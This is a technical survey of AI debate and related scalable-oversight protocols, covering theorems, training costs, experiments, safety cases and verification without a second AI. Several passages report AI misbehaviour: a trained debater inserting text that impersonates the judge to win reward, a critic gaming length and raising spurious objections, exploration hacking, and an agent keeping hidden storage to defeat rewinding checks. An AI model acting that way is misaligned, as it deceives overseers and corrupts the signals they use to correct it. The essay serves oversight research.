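The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also requires more precision than necessary in the early rounds. It applies the same tolerance δ = η/(2d + 1) to every round, but the early stakes are tiny, so Alice can gain little from Bob's errors there. Bob could be much less precise near the top of the tree without giving her more than the proof allows.

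The last split is difficult because the human check that follows it has full stakes. In the majority example, δ is about one in 20 million. Relaxing the early rounds would remove most of the computation added by having many rounds, but not the factor of ρ^(2d). Proving a saving at practical sizes would require a better way to construct Bob's probabilities near the bottom of the tree, or a proof that he can be less accurate there.

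### The number of debates in training

The reward gap determines how easily training can favor honest play over dishonest play. In naive recursion, if Bob guesses, he finds the flaw in an obfuscated argument about once in q^d debates. Until he does, Alice earns as much by lying as by telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover–estimator debate needs roughly ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal.

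This reduces the number of debates for the majorities of three from about 3.5 billion to about 5,000. It does not reduce the number for the halved proof, where the gap is 1 in 2 million and a Bob who guesses finds the flaw once in a million debates.

Estimating ρ^d debates means treating the gap as the chance of a rare but obvious event, such as Bob finding a flaw. In prover–estimator debate, the gap is a small difference between average payoffs, so noise matters too. If Bob is nearly certain about every claim, Alice's payoff hardly varies, and a few debates may be enough to detect the gap. But if he often gives probabilities near one half, the human check can change her payoff by about half a point either way. Detecting a gap of size Δ amid that much noise takes about 1/Δ² debates, by the standard sampling bounds used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. That is about 25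 million debates for the majorities and over 4 trillion for the halved proof.

A developer could remove part of this noise. In every round before the human check, the protocol draws an outcome at random from probabilities that Bob has already stated. Giving Alice her average payoff under those probabilities would remove the variation from the draws without changing her expected payoff. The variation in the human check would remain.

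Total computation is the number of debates multiplied by the computation each one takes. If Bob needed as much computation as the theorem allows, a training run of ρ^d debates would take computation proportional to ρ^(3d). For the majorities of three, ρ³ is 3.375, which is above 3, so by this estimate the total would never fall below that of naive recursion, where each debate takes little computation. Prover–estimator debate would then use more machine computation but fewer debates. That could still be worthwhile, because every debate also uses a human judgement.

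In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau argued that debate's practical relevance depends on how much training costs. He thought that language models already apply what they learn on checkable tasks fairly well to questions that are harder to check, such as which experiment a researcher should run next, so debate has to make this transfer more reliable at an acceptable cost.

Barnes wrote in the same thread that stability and compactness trade off against each other. In her view, the important factor is how quickly exploring the tree provides evidence about which debater is dishonest. The formula for the reward gap supports this view. An argument with three levels and a ρ of 4 has a gap of 1 in 256, about twenty times the gap for an argument with 20 levels and a ρ of 1.5. A short argument with less stable splits can therefore be much easier to train on than a long one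 with more stable splits.

### The number of human judgements

Prover–estimator debate uses one human judgement per debate, however large the tree is, so a training run uses as many judgements as it has debates. For the majorities of three, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate gives about 5,000 judgements. The number rises to perhaps 25 million if the payoffs are noisy, compared with about 3.5 billion for naive recursion. Doubly-efficient debate with a consistent judge also needs at most one judgement per debate, but its reward gap is 1, so each debate shows clearly which side was right. When judgement varies, the protocol as printed can need millions of judgements for a single dispute.

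The figure of 5,000 is close to the minimum that Li and colleagues proved for checking a single claim with human judgement as a black box. For a tree with the same depth and ρ, being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × 1.5²⁰, or about 2,700, judgements. Training doesn't have to meet this minimum for each question, because Alice can learn from debates about many questions. But a developer who wanted to settle one claim without relying on what the debaters had learned from debates about other claims would need more than one judgement.

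Developers often reduce human work by training a reward model to imitate human judges from a limited sample of their answers. In prover–estimator debate, that model would have to be extremely accurate. The final check has a stake of 1, but in the majority example Alice earns only about 1/5,000 for a truthful opening answer. If in just one debate out of 5,000 she could find a mistake by the reward model that Bob hadn't anticipated, she would gain about as much as from telling the truth.

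## What happens when language models are trained to play

The theorems describe debaters who already play well, and a developer has to produce those debaters by training. For prover–estimator debate, the training has to achieve several things:

- Bob's replies must be nearly the best available to him, and Alice's strategy must be nearly the best one given those replies. Each debater's average payoff may fall short of ideal play by less than ε/ρ^(d+1). In the caffeine debate, with ε at 1%, that is about 0.0044, compared with a stake of 1 in the human check.
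- Bob's probabilities must be accurate enough on average that Alice can't profit from his errors.
- Bob must know what Alice knows.
- Alice must find stable arguments and be able to answer every subclaim in them.
- Training must settle on the equilibrium in which Alice leads and Bob follows.

Doubly-efficient debate needs less, because its honest strategies are explicit, although its debaters still have to predict human answers very accurately.

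Few experiments test any of this. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models on prover–estimator debate, and nobody appears to have trained them on doubly-efficient debate. Other researchers have studied debate with simpler rules, and their results are relevant to one or two of the conditions.

### A first attempt with small models

Guan and Hou, at Harvard, presented their experiment at the 2026 AAAI Summer Symposium. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. In each debate, the prover and estimator started from the claim that a particular option was correct, and the prover chose the path the debate took. At the end, Guan and Hou used stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of the human judge and took a majority vote over several independent checks.

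Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, each with three complete debates per question. After every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to lower its Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. They used the stronger models' judgments as the truth. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

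They updated the prover every fifth iteration, following the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update the estimator several times for each prover update. The prover's updates used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for splits that led to the right answer. A penalty discouraged it from drifting from the original model.

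Guan and Hou describe two trained baselines but report no results for either. One is a single model that answers directly, and the other is ordinary recursive debate, in which a challenger picks the subclaim. They compare their trained models only with untrained versions of the same two models, in debates on 300 held-out questions.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score didn't spike as high as in the untrained run, but it kept fluctuating, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The larger one ran for four days and used 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to complete 120 iterations.

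One debate by the trained 3-billion-parameter model shows what went wrong. The first subclaim misrepresented the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near one half at every level, even though its prompt contained the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute these results to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that the rules of a game may reward honesty at equilibrium while ordinary gradient-based training fails to reach that equilibrium. They think the failures are structural rather than a result of using small models, but they don't think the failures refute prover–estimator debate.

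### Which assumption failed

Guan and Hou's evidence can't support a conclusion about equilibria, because neither debater got close to one. In 100 iterations the prover received at most 20 updates, each with a penalty for large changes. The paper's abstract describes debaters that converge to degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. But in the measurements, the prover barely changed and earned no lasting reward from the estimator's errors. Guan and Hou also list model size as their first limitation.

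The theory predicts that the prover's reward, apart from the opening reward, will be near zero whenever the estimator is good, so a reward near zero isn't in itself a sign of failure. Here, though, it more likely means that neither model could tell which subclaims were true.

Guan and Hou didn't train the estimator on the protocol's payoffs, so those payoffs can't explain why it failed to learn. In the actual protocol, Bob has no labels for the subclaims. He learns only from what he wins or loses against Alice, so a weak Alice can lead him to misjudge the subclaims.

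Suppose Bob gives the true claim in the caffeine debate a probability of 0.4 and then returns to the truth in round 1. His lie lowers Alice's opening reward by 0.267. If she always says that 0.4 is too low, she gains 0.4 in round 1, and Bob would have done better to be honest. But if she names the right direction only 60% of the time, she gains 0.4 in 60% of debates and loses 0.4 in the rest. Her average gain is then 0.08, which is less than the 0.267 she lost, so Bob does better by lying.

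To deter Bob when ρ = 1.5, Alice must name the right direction more than five times in six. In general, she must do so with a probability above ½(1 + 1/ρ). Until she can, training rewards Bob for contradicting her opening answer, whether or not it is true. A designer can lower this threshold by choosing a larger ρ, but the opening reward also falls. With ρ = 4, the threshold is 62.5%, and the opening reward in this one-level debate drops from 0.444 to 0.0625.

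Guan and Hou used labels, so their estimator didn't face this problem. It failed at an easier task than Bob's. Even if it had succeeded, the labels would have limited what the result showed, since nobody has labels for subclaims that people can't judge.

The training probably failed because the models produced no proper arguments to debate. Guan and Hou describe no rule for combining the answers to subclaims, and their prover could write any subclaims at all. When a subclaim has little to do with its parent, comparing the estimator's probabilities for the two is meaningless, and a verdict on the last subclaim is weak evidence about the first claim. Consistent with this, Guan and Hou found that the rewards correlated only weakly with correctness.

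Guan and Hou took a majority vote among the judge's checks to represent the stability condition. Voting makes the judge less noisy, but stability concerns how errors in the subclaims combine into an error about the parent claim, so the experiment didn't test stability. It didn't test obfuscation either, because they kept the trees shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

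Their plan for future work would separate the possible causes. They would start with claims that a program can check, keep only coherent splits, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities improved. They would then train both debaters together, and turn to obfuscated arguments only once that training was stable.

### Learning to judge and learning to persuade

Larger models can learn something close to Bob's job when trained with labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a fixed Alice solve competition-style mathematics problems and trained only Bob, using the correct answers as labels. Bob became reasonably good at judging Alice's solutions to new problems when rewarded for saying whether they were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading a weaker judge model to the right verdict.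 The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or changed its verdict too rarely.

Estimating probabilities resembles the task that Bob learned well. An estimator doesn't have to persuade anyone with prose, which may be an advantage of prover–estimator debate. But the final answer to a mathematics problem is a well-defined claim, unlike the subclaims in Guan and Hou's debates, and Bob again had labels. It is unknown whether he could learn equally well from the protocol's payoffs.

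Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest practical ways to get the probabilities. A developer could ask a model the same question several times and count its answers, or use the probability it assigns to the word "true". Both debaters could also read an argument step by step and say whether each step seems true, so that the developer could see where they disagree.

### Training both debaters at once

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob argued that it was wrong. A weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge model never changed, and neither debater's reward depended on the true answers.

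When Alice trained against the judge alone, she learned to fool it. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob in the game, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak with the judge alone.

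This is good evidence that an opponent can make training against a weak judge safer, at least in mathematics. It doesn't test the theorems about how much computation an honest debater needs, although Bob's role looks much like the one in doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol one wrong step settles the debate, but in the DeepMind experiment the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a wrong step can still end in the right answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, as Kenton and colleagues point out.

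The payoffs also gave Bob a reason to attack every solution. He was instructed to confirm correct ones, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he often complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording. Prover–estimator debate doesn't reward this behaviour if Alice is honest and skilled, because Bob then loses by denying a true claim.

Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. An estimator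 who states only numbers has fewer ways to mislead the judge, but Alice still chooses the wording of the claim that the judge finally sees.

### How good Bob's replies are

Kenton and colleagues checked whether training had settled by matching each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved against a fixed version of Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed version of Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that the players were cycling through strategies that beat one another.

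The equilibrium theorem requires more than this. Neighbouring versions of Bob may share a weakness, so a very different Bob might still beat the final Alice. There is some reason to think Bob could have done better. The model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, yet the trained Bob often raised quibbles that seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

Researchers also disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with an untrained critic was no better than using the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside Alice. In a 2026 experiment, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, found no measurable benefit from improving the critic.

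Arcadia Alignment selected debaters' outputs instead of training the models. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every solution–critique pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the critic chose the most damaging of ten critiques of each solution and the proposer chose the best of ten solutions, taking those critiques into account. This follows the leader–follower order, because the critic responds to a solution that is already fixed.

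Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone sometimes lowered accuracy, because the judge gave higher scores to persuasive wrong answers. Adding an ordinary critique corrected this in programming and formal proof. Picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one changed accuracy by less than the margin of error.

Both findings could be right. Choosing among ten solutions gives a proposer little chance to discover a trick that works against the critic on every question, whereas a long training run gives it many. Arcadia Alignment also notes that a better critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. With 28 questions, the researchers couldn't have detected a small benefit. The method is also expensive to extend, since it took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question with 20 rebuttals to every critique.

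### What learning theory promises

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players could learn a game with as many moves as a debate. It measures progress by regret, which here is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the single best move in every round. If both players' average regret approaches zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

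The standard algorithms have to consider every possible move, and there are 2^1000 possible moves if each is a 1,000-bit reply. Chen and colleagues therefore give each player an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

Surprisingly, perfect best replies aren't enough. A player who always chooses the move that would have worked best in the past is predictable, and an opponent can exploit that. An earlier result that they cite shows that, with such an oracle, an efficient player's regret can still grow as the square root of the number of moves, which is 2^500 in this example. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret after T rounds with N possible moves is only

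O(√(T × ln N)).

For 1,000-bit replies, ln N is about 693. Ignoring constants, average regret falls to 1% of the largest payoff after about 7 million rounds. Reaching the 0.0044 allowed in the caffeine debate would take about 35 million rounds.

This result shows that an enormous number of moves doesn't by itself make a debate impossible to learn, but it leaves open whether training a language model works like the noisy oracle. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with GPT-3.5 in all the roles. They added noise to the scores the debaters saw and randomness to the debaters' replies. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer more often than in a version without noise (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). The evidence is weak because they tried three variants and trained no model.

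The soundness theorem for prover–estimator debate also doesn't directly cover low-regret training. The theorem constructs Bob for one fixed Alice, whereas low-regret guarantees apply to average play, which mixes many past versions of Alice.

Updating Bob several times for each update to Alice follows the theorem more directly, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't say how many updates Bob needs. They also recommend giving the debaters different roles. In much of the earlier experimental work, the debaters' roles differed only in speaking order.

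Their schedule is awkward to use with a shared model like the one in the DeepMind experiment, because Alice has to stay fixed while Bob adapts, and every update to Bob would also change her. Separate models avoid this, but they can drift apart in what they know and, as Kenton and colleagues note, they double the memory needed for the weights.

Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training method. They suggested keeping only its main features, such as Alice's control of the path and her reward for naming the direction of Bob's errors. Nobody has shown that a looser version keeps the theorem's guarantee.

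### Equal knowledge, stability and obfuscation

When one model plays both Alice and Bob, they have the same weights and so start with the same knowledge. Irving's case for equal knowledge also relies on Bob being able to see Alice's reasoning or context, but in the DeepMind experiment each debater reasoned privately before speaking. Guan and Hou started both debaters from the same model but then trained them separately. Neither team checked whether Bob could answer the questions that Alice could. A developer could check this by putting the same subclaims to both.

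Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, show why knowledge matters in a simpler form of debate. They tested five pairs of untrained models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and visual puzzles. A critic made the judge better at recognising right and wrong answers in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. The study did not test the doubly-efficient or prover–estimator protocols. In prover–estimator debate, the most important comparison is between Bob and Alice.

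No experiment has measured the stability of trained debaters' arguments. Researchers often use mathematics and programming tasks because they can check the answers, but many arguments in these fields depend on every step being right. Researchers would learn little from success on such tasks about subjects where people pool evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters supply machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

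Earlier experiments with language models didn't test these conditions either. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage, while Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects, or none, when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Neither team trained its debaters to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train theirs, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but again on passages that the judge could see only through quotations. An honest debater there mostly needs to find a good quotation, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments whose flaws are infeasible to find.

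The debates between people at OpenAI are therefore still the main practical evidence about obfuscated arguments. In his 2025 exchange with Barnes, Irving said he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to probe such arguments. A direct test would give both debaters a claim they know to be false and an argument whose flaw neither can find, then measure how often Alice wins as the argument gets longer.

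### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They had prover–estimator debate in mind as the training method. The developer would have to show four things:

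1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction from growing too large.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

To show that training has reached an equilibrium, the developer has to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Matching neighbouring versions of the debaters against each other wouldn't reveal this, because they might all be avoiding the same move. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The comparison would have to be very precise in a deep debate, where the reward for honesty is tiny, and it would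 miss a strategy that Bob was also avoiding. Buhl and colleagues expect a reliable guarantee to need new methods for examining the inside of a model.

One result from Kenton and colleagues is mildly encouraging. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training still raised her accuracy to about its usual peak. At first she obeyed, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. But it is much easier for training to override a line in a prompt than a model's own effort to resist training, and Kenton and colleagues left learned misbehaviour for future work.

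The limit on mistakes at equilibrium depends on the protocol's theorem and on judges who reliably reward correct answers. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case before Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the first version of the theorem, which contained a mistake. Even the corrected version allows nearly 5% of answers to be wrong when ε is 1%. A research agent could do considerable damage if those answers were the important ones, so the safety case relies heavily on restricting where the agent works and what it works on. Buhl and colleagues would have it work in an offline data centre that the company resets regularly, on questions that don't involve value judgements. They would also keep training the system as new questions came in, to stop its error rate from drifting upwards.

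They did not think a developer could yet make a strong case of this kind. Their treatment of stability also needs revising. They expected the protocol to return no answer when a question lacks a stable argument, so that instability would make it less useful but not less safe. But the published rules don't let Alice abstain. A developer would have to either add a way to abstain and prove that the guarantee still holds, or show that nearly all the questions the agent faces have stable arguments.

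## Protocols with one prover, with rewinding or with fewer questions to the judge

A debate protects the judge only if the second debater finds the first one's errors. Developers have to train a debater to do this, and a safety case would have to show that the training worked. *How to Avoid Debate*, by three researchers at MIT, objects to the whole approach on the grounds that it needs two AIs with equal abilities and good reasons to argue, at least one of which has to be truthful. The researchers therefore look for ways to check an AI's work without a second AI.

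The debate theorems don't assume that either debater is truthful, but a user who accepts an answer because nobody refuted it is relying on the opponent to play honestly.

### One prover and a sample of the human judgements

The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* check the same kind of claim as doubly-efficient debate, that a known program M outputs 1 when people answer its questions. One AI, the prover, makes the claim, and the verifier does not trust it. Classical single-prover proofs fail here because their final check needs a human answer to a meaningless question. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no single-prover protocol can save human work on every program. If M's output depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all.

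The MIT researchers therefore require M to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes M's later questions, those changes don't count as additional errors.

Suppose M really outputs 0 and the prover claims 1. Any record of questions and answers that leads M to output 1 must then contain more than a fraction ε of wrong answers, so a random sample will probably include one. The most economical protocol for people works like this:

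1. The prover runs M and records every question to a person with its answer. It compresses the record into a short fingerprint with a collision-resistant hash function and sends the fingerprint to the verifier. The prover can't change the record afterwards unless it can break the hash function.
2. The prover shows, with a cryptographic method that Kilian published in 1992, that it has a record with this fingerprint that leads M to output 1. This step takes the recorded answers as given, so it concerns an ordinary computation and involves no people.
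3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they belong to the record.
4. People answer the same questions. The verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

All the algebra takes place in the second step, so people only ever see ordinary questions.

In the caffeine meta-analysis, suppose the conclusion would survive reversing any ten of the judgements about the 100 studies. Then ε is 10%, and people judge 20 of the studies again. A prover with a false conclusion passes this check with probability at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 10,000 studies and the same ε, 20 judgements would still be enough. The theorem's bound on the chance of accepting a false claim is rounded up to one half, and repeated runs reduce that chance.

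The verifier needs O(1/ε) human judgements, a constant number of messages, and computation roughly proportional to 1/ε plus the length of the input. The prover's computation is polynomial in the size of M, but the theorem doesn't give the exponent.

Doubly-efficient debate with a consistent judge settles the same claim with at most one human judgement, whether or not M is robust. For the contract in which all 1,000 passages must be acceptable, changing the judgement on one passage can change the verdict, so a verifier with one prover would have to check every passage. In a debate, the opponent points to the bad passage, and the judge needs to check only that one.

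Robustness is related to the stability that prover–estimator debate requires. If the result of a split stays the same when any fraction ε of the answers is wrong, its ρ is at most 1/ε, which follows from giving each of the q subclaims a weight of 1/(εq). But a small ρ doesn't imply robustness. When one subclaim out of a hundred determines the result, ρ is only 1, but a wrong answer to that subclaim reverses the result.

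A prover that predicts human answers imperfectly does better under sampling than under debate. With 99% accuracy on each of 100 judgements, an honest debater writes a transcript without errors only 37% of the time, while the single prover passes 20 random checks 82% of the time. A verifier could presumably also allow a few mismatches, since they don't change M's output, although the theorem doesn't cover that version.

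The theorem and its proof assume that the same question always gets the same answer, so they don't cover reviewers who disagree. If a quarter of reviewers disagreed with the recorded answer on every study, an honest prover would pass 20 checks only 0.3% of the time.

### Verification without the hash function

*How to Avoid Debate* also gives a protocol that remains sound against a prover with unlimited computation. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover sends checksums from an error-correcting code, which tie it to one record among those close to the true one. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the factor for the desired reliability, the verifier needs d/ε human judgements and

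d × (εℓD + 1/ε + n)

steps of computation. Here ℓ is the number of questions M asks, D is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, n is the length of the input, and d is the number of stages in which questions depend on earlier answers.

The term εℓD creates a trade-off between human judgements and machine computation. Suppose M asks a million questions in one stage, D is 100 and ε is 10%. Ignoring constants, the verifier needs about 10 human judgements and 10 million steps. A program that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier may set ε to 0.01% instead. Its computation then falls to about 20,000 steps, plus the time to read the input, but the human judgements rise to 10,000. Most developers would prefer the extra computation to the extra human judgements.

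Another protocol uses one query and doesn't require M to be robust, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at a random point, so a person can't serve as the oracle. A developer can extend a database to such a polynomial, but its value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to compute it.

In all these protocols, the verifier has a description of M. The MIT researchers leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to do. Doubly-efficient debate partly covers that case, because the prover may propose a plan if a known program can check it.

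### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash function with rewinding, which developers can do to an AI model but not to an outside company. Developers can save a snapshot of the model's state, ask it a question, then restore the snapshot and ask a different question, which the model answers with no memory of the first.

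A verifier can rewind the prover to read a few entries of a long record without receiving all of it. Before asking for each entry, the verifier restores the prover to the moment when it finished computing the record. Each answer can then depend only on what had happened by that moment and on the entry requested, as if the prover had written the record down in advance. Without rewinding, a dishonest prover could adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones. Cross-examination serves the same purpose in doubly-efficient debate.

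Checking a sample of the human judgements catches a dishonest prover because many of them must be wrong. But a single false step of ordinary computation could also change the output, and the sample wouldn't catch it. In a debate, the opponent searches for that step. Here, the prover instead encodes its whole transcript with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different transcripts differ in a large share of positions. The verifier can then detect even one false step by reading a few positions and running algebraic checks.

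The main theorem describes M as a circuit of S elementary operations, called gates, with n input bits and m output bits. The verifier reads the circuit once in advance and can reuse that work for other inputs. For each claim, it then needs O(1/ε) human judgements and computation proportional to n + m + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The prover's computation is linear in S, plus a term of about 1/ε. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computation, and repeated runs make this probability as small as the developer likes. In the meta-analysis with ε at 10%, one run samples 18 judgements.

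The rewound prover's honest computation is close to that of doubly-efficient debate, where each of the two debaters needs O(T log T) time for a program of T steps. The prover needs time linear in the number of gates, but turning a T-step program into gates adds logarithmic factors. The practical overhead also looks similar. In Guan and colleagues' implementation, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the largest programs directly. In debate, keeping track of positions in a million-step program multiplies each debater's work by up to 20. These figures come from different kinds of programs, so they don't show which method is faster. Debate needs less human work, with at most one judgement instead of 18.

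### An experiment with 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits, using the same kind of judge as the 2018 debate experiment, a classifier that sees six pixels. Each program ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image, checked whether it recognised a given digit in each set, and output the majority answer.

As the number of questions grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number that the verifier itself asked the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million questions, and at 67 million it took 12% of the time. In these timings, the classifier's answers came from a lookup table. If every answer required a person or a large model, the verifier would start saving time with much smaller programs.

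This is good evidence that the protocol runs as designed, but the test was easy. The researchers chose images for which the majority was fairly secure, and the programs tolerated about 30% wrong answers. They point out that the verifier could also have estimated such a majority without a prover, by sampling about 76 views itself. A prover becomes useful when M processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and their programs did neither.

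In a test on an ordinary computation without human or model judgements, the rewound prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock, a proof system that uses hashing. The rewound prover didn't have to hash its records, and it could work at a lower security level because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run instead of unlimited private retries.

Avoiding cryptography may also be safer. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. If these results are correct, another preprint gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem that much of today's encryption relies on.

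The guarantee from rewinding fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, an AI agent that can write to a file or contact another system could save a note about the first question and read it before answering the second. Cross-examination has the same weakness. The theorem also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. Copying a real model's state takes time, and the verifier restores it before every query.

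### When the verifier runs the opponent itself

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether someone can check an AI's answer without seeing the confidential data behind it. A *zero-knowledge* protocol convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. To extend their result from one prover to debate, they show how to turn a debate into a single-prover protocol.

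The new verifier runs the honest opponent's program and the judge's program, passes their messages to the prover, and adopts the judge's verdict. An honest prover beats every opponent when the claim is true, and the honest opponent beats every prover when the claim is false, so the protocol with one prover is as complete and sound as the debate. The new verifier needs only polynomial time if the honest opponent does.

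The verifier could therefore get an equally reliable verdict by running the honest strategy itself, but the second debater saves it work. Chiesa and colleagues note that a second prover allows verification with little computation in cases where a single prover can't.

In the cross-examination protocol of doubly-efficient debate, the honest opponent runs M in full and compares the result with the prover's transcript. If the verifier did this instead, it would need the answer to every question that comes up in M's run, so people would have to judge all 100 studies. The verifier would also know M's output by the end, so the prover would be useful only for finding a plan or solution for M to check.

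A trained opponent avoids this human work by predicting what people would say. A developer who had a trusted model that accurately predicted human answers could use it to run the honest opponent's program and wouldn't need to train an opponent. Without such a model, the second debater keeps human work low on programs that aren't robust.

The same construction doesn't directly apply to prover–estimator debate. It needs a single honest opponent who beats every prover, but the proof gives a different Bob for each Alice, and nobody knows how to describe him explicitly.

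### Hidden data and signed answers

The privacy result is negative. Chiesa and colleagues illustrate it with a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every one of m laboratory tests. The formal version has 2^m possible molecules, and each test has a random result. A dishonest company could pick any molecule and pretend that it passed. The verifier can detect the lie only by having the laboratory test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So a verifier that reliably rejects false claims must learn the secret when the claim is true. Debate doesn't help, because the opponent and judge together would have to learn it.

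Chiesa and colleagues get around this with another way to check answers without an opponent, one that doesn't require M to be robust. The laboratory, person or computer that answers M's questions digitally signs each answer. The prover collects the signed answers and proves cryptographically that they lead M to accept, without revealing them. The verifier asks no questions and needs only the public key to check the signatures.

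This works well when a database or a model on trusted hardware answers the questions, because computers can sign answers with little computation. It saves no human work when people answer, because the prover needs a genuine signature for every answer and can't substitute its own predictions. People would have to judge and sign all 100 studies.

### How few bits the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep both debaters and count how many bits the judge has to read. They show that about log n bits are enough for every problem that debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge. The result also allows the judge's program to differ for each input length, which gives the class PSPACE/poly.

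The proof uses cross-examination to check the judge's computation. Any polynomial-time judge is equivalent to a circuit of m gates, where m is at most some fixed power of n. The debaters hold the original debate. Alice then writes down the output of every gate in the judge's circuit, ending with a verdict in her favour. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's address, which takes log m bits, and its output and two inputs, which take three more. If m is n³, log m is 3 log n, so the judge reads O(log n) bits.

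The judge can't do much better. If it reads ℓ bits and uses each one to decide where to look next, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, ℓ must therefore be at least log n. Letting the judge flip coins lowers this minimum by at most three bits. The same counting shows that log n bits are not enough for any problem outside PSPACE/poly, because the judge could then read only polynomially many positions in the debate, and a table of polynomial size would describe everything it does.

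Proving that a particular problem in NP needs slightly more, such as log n + 6 bits, would be a major advance because it would also prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

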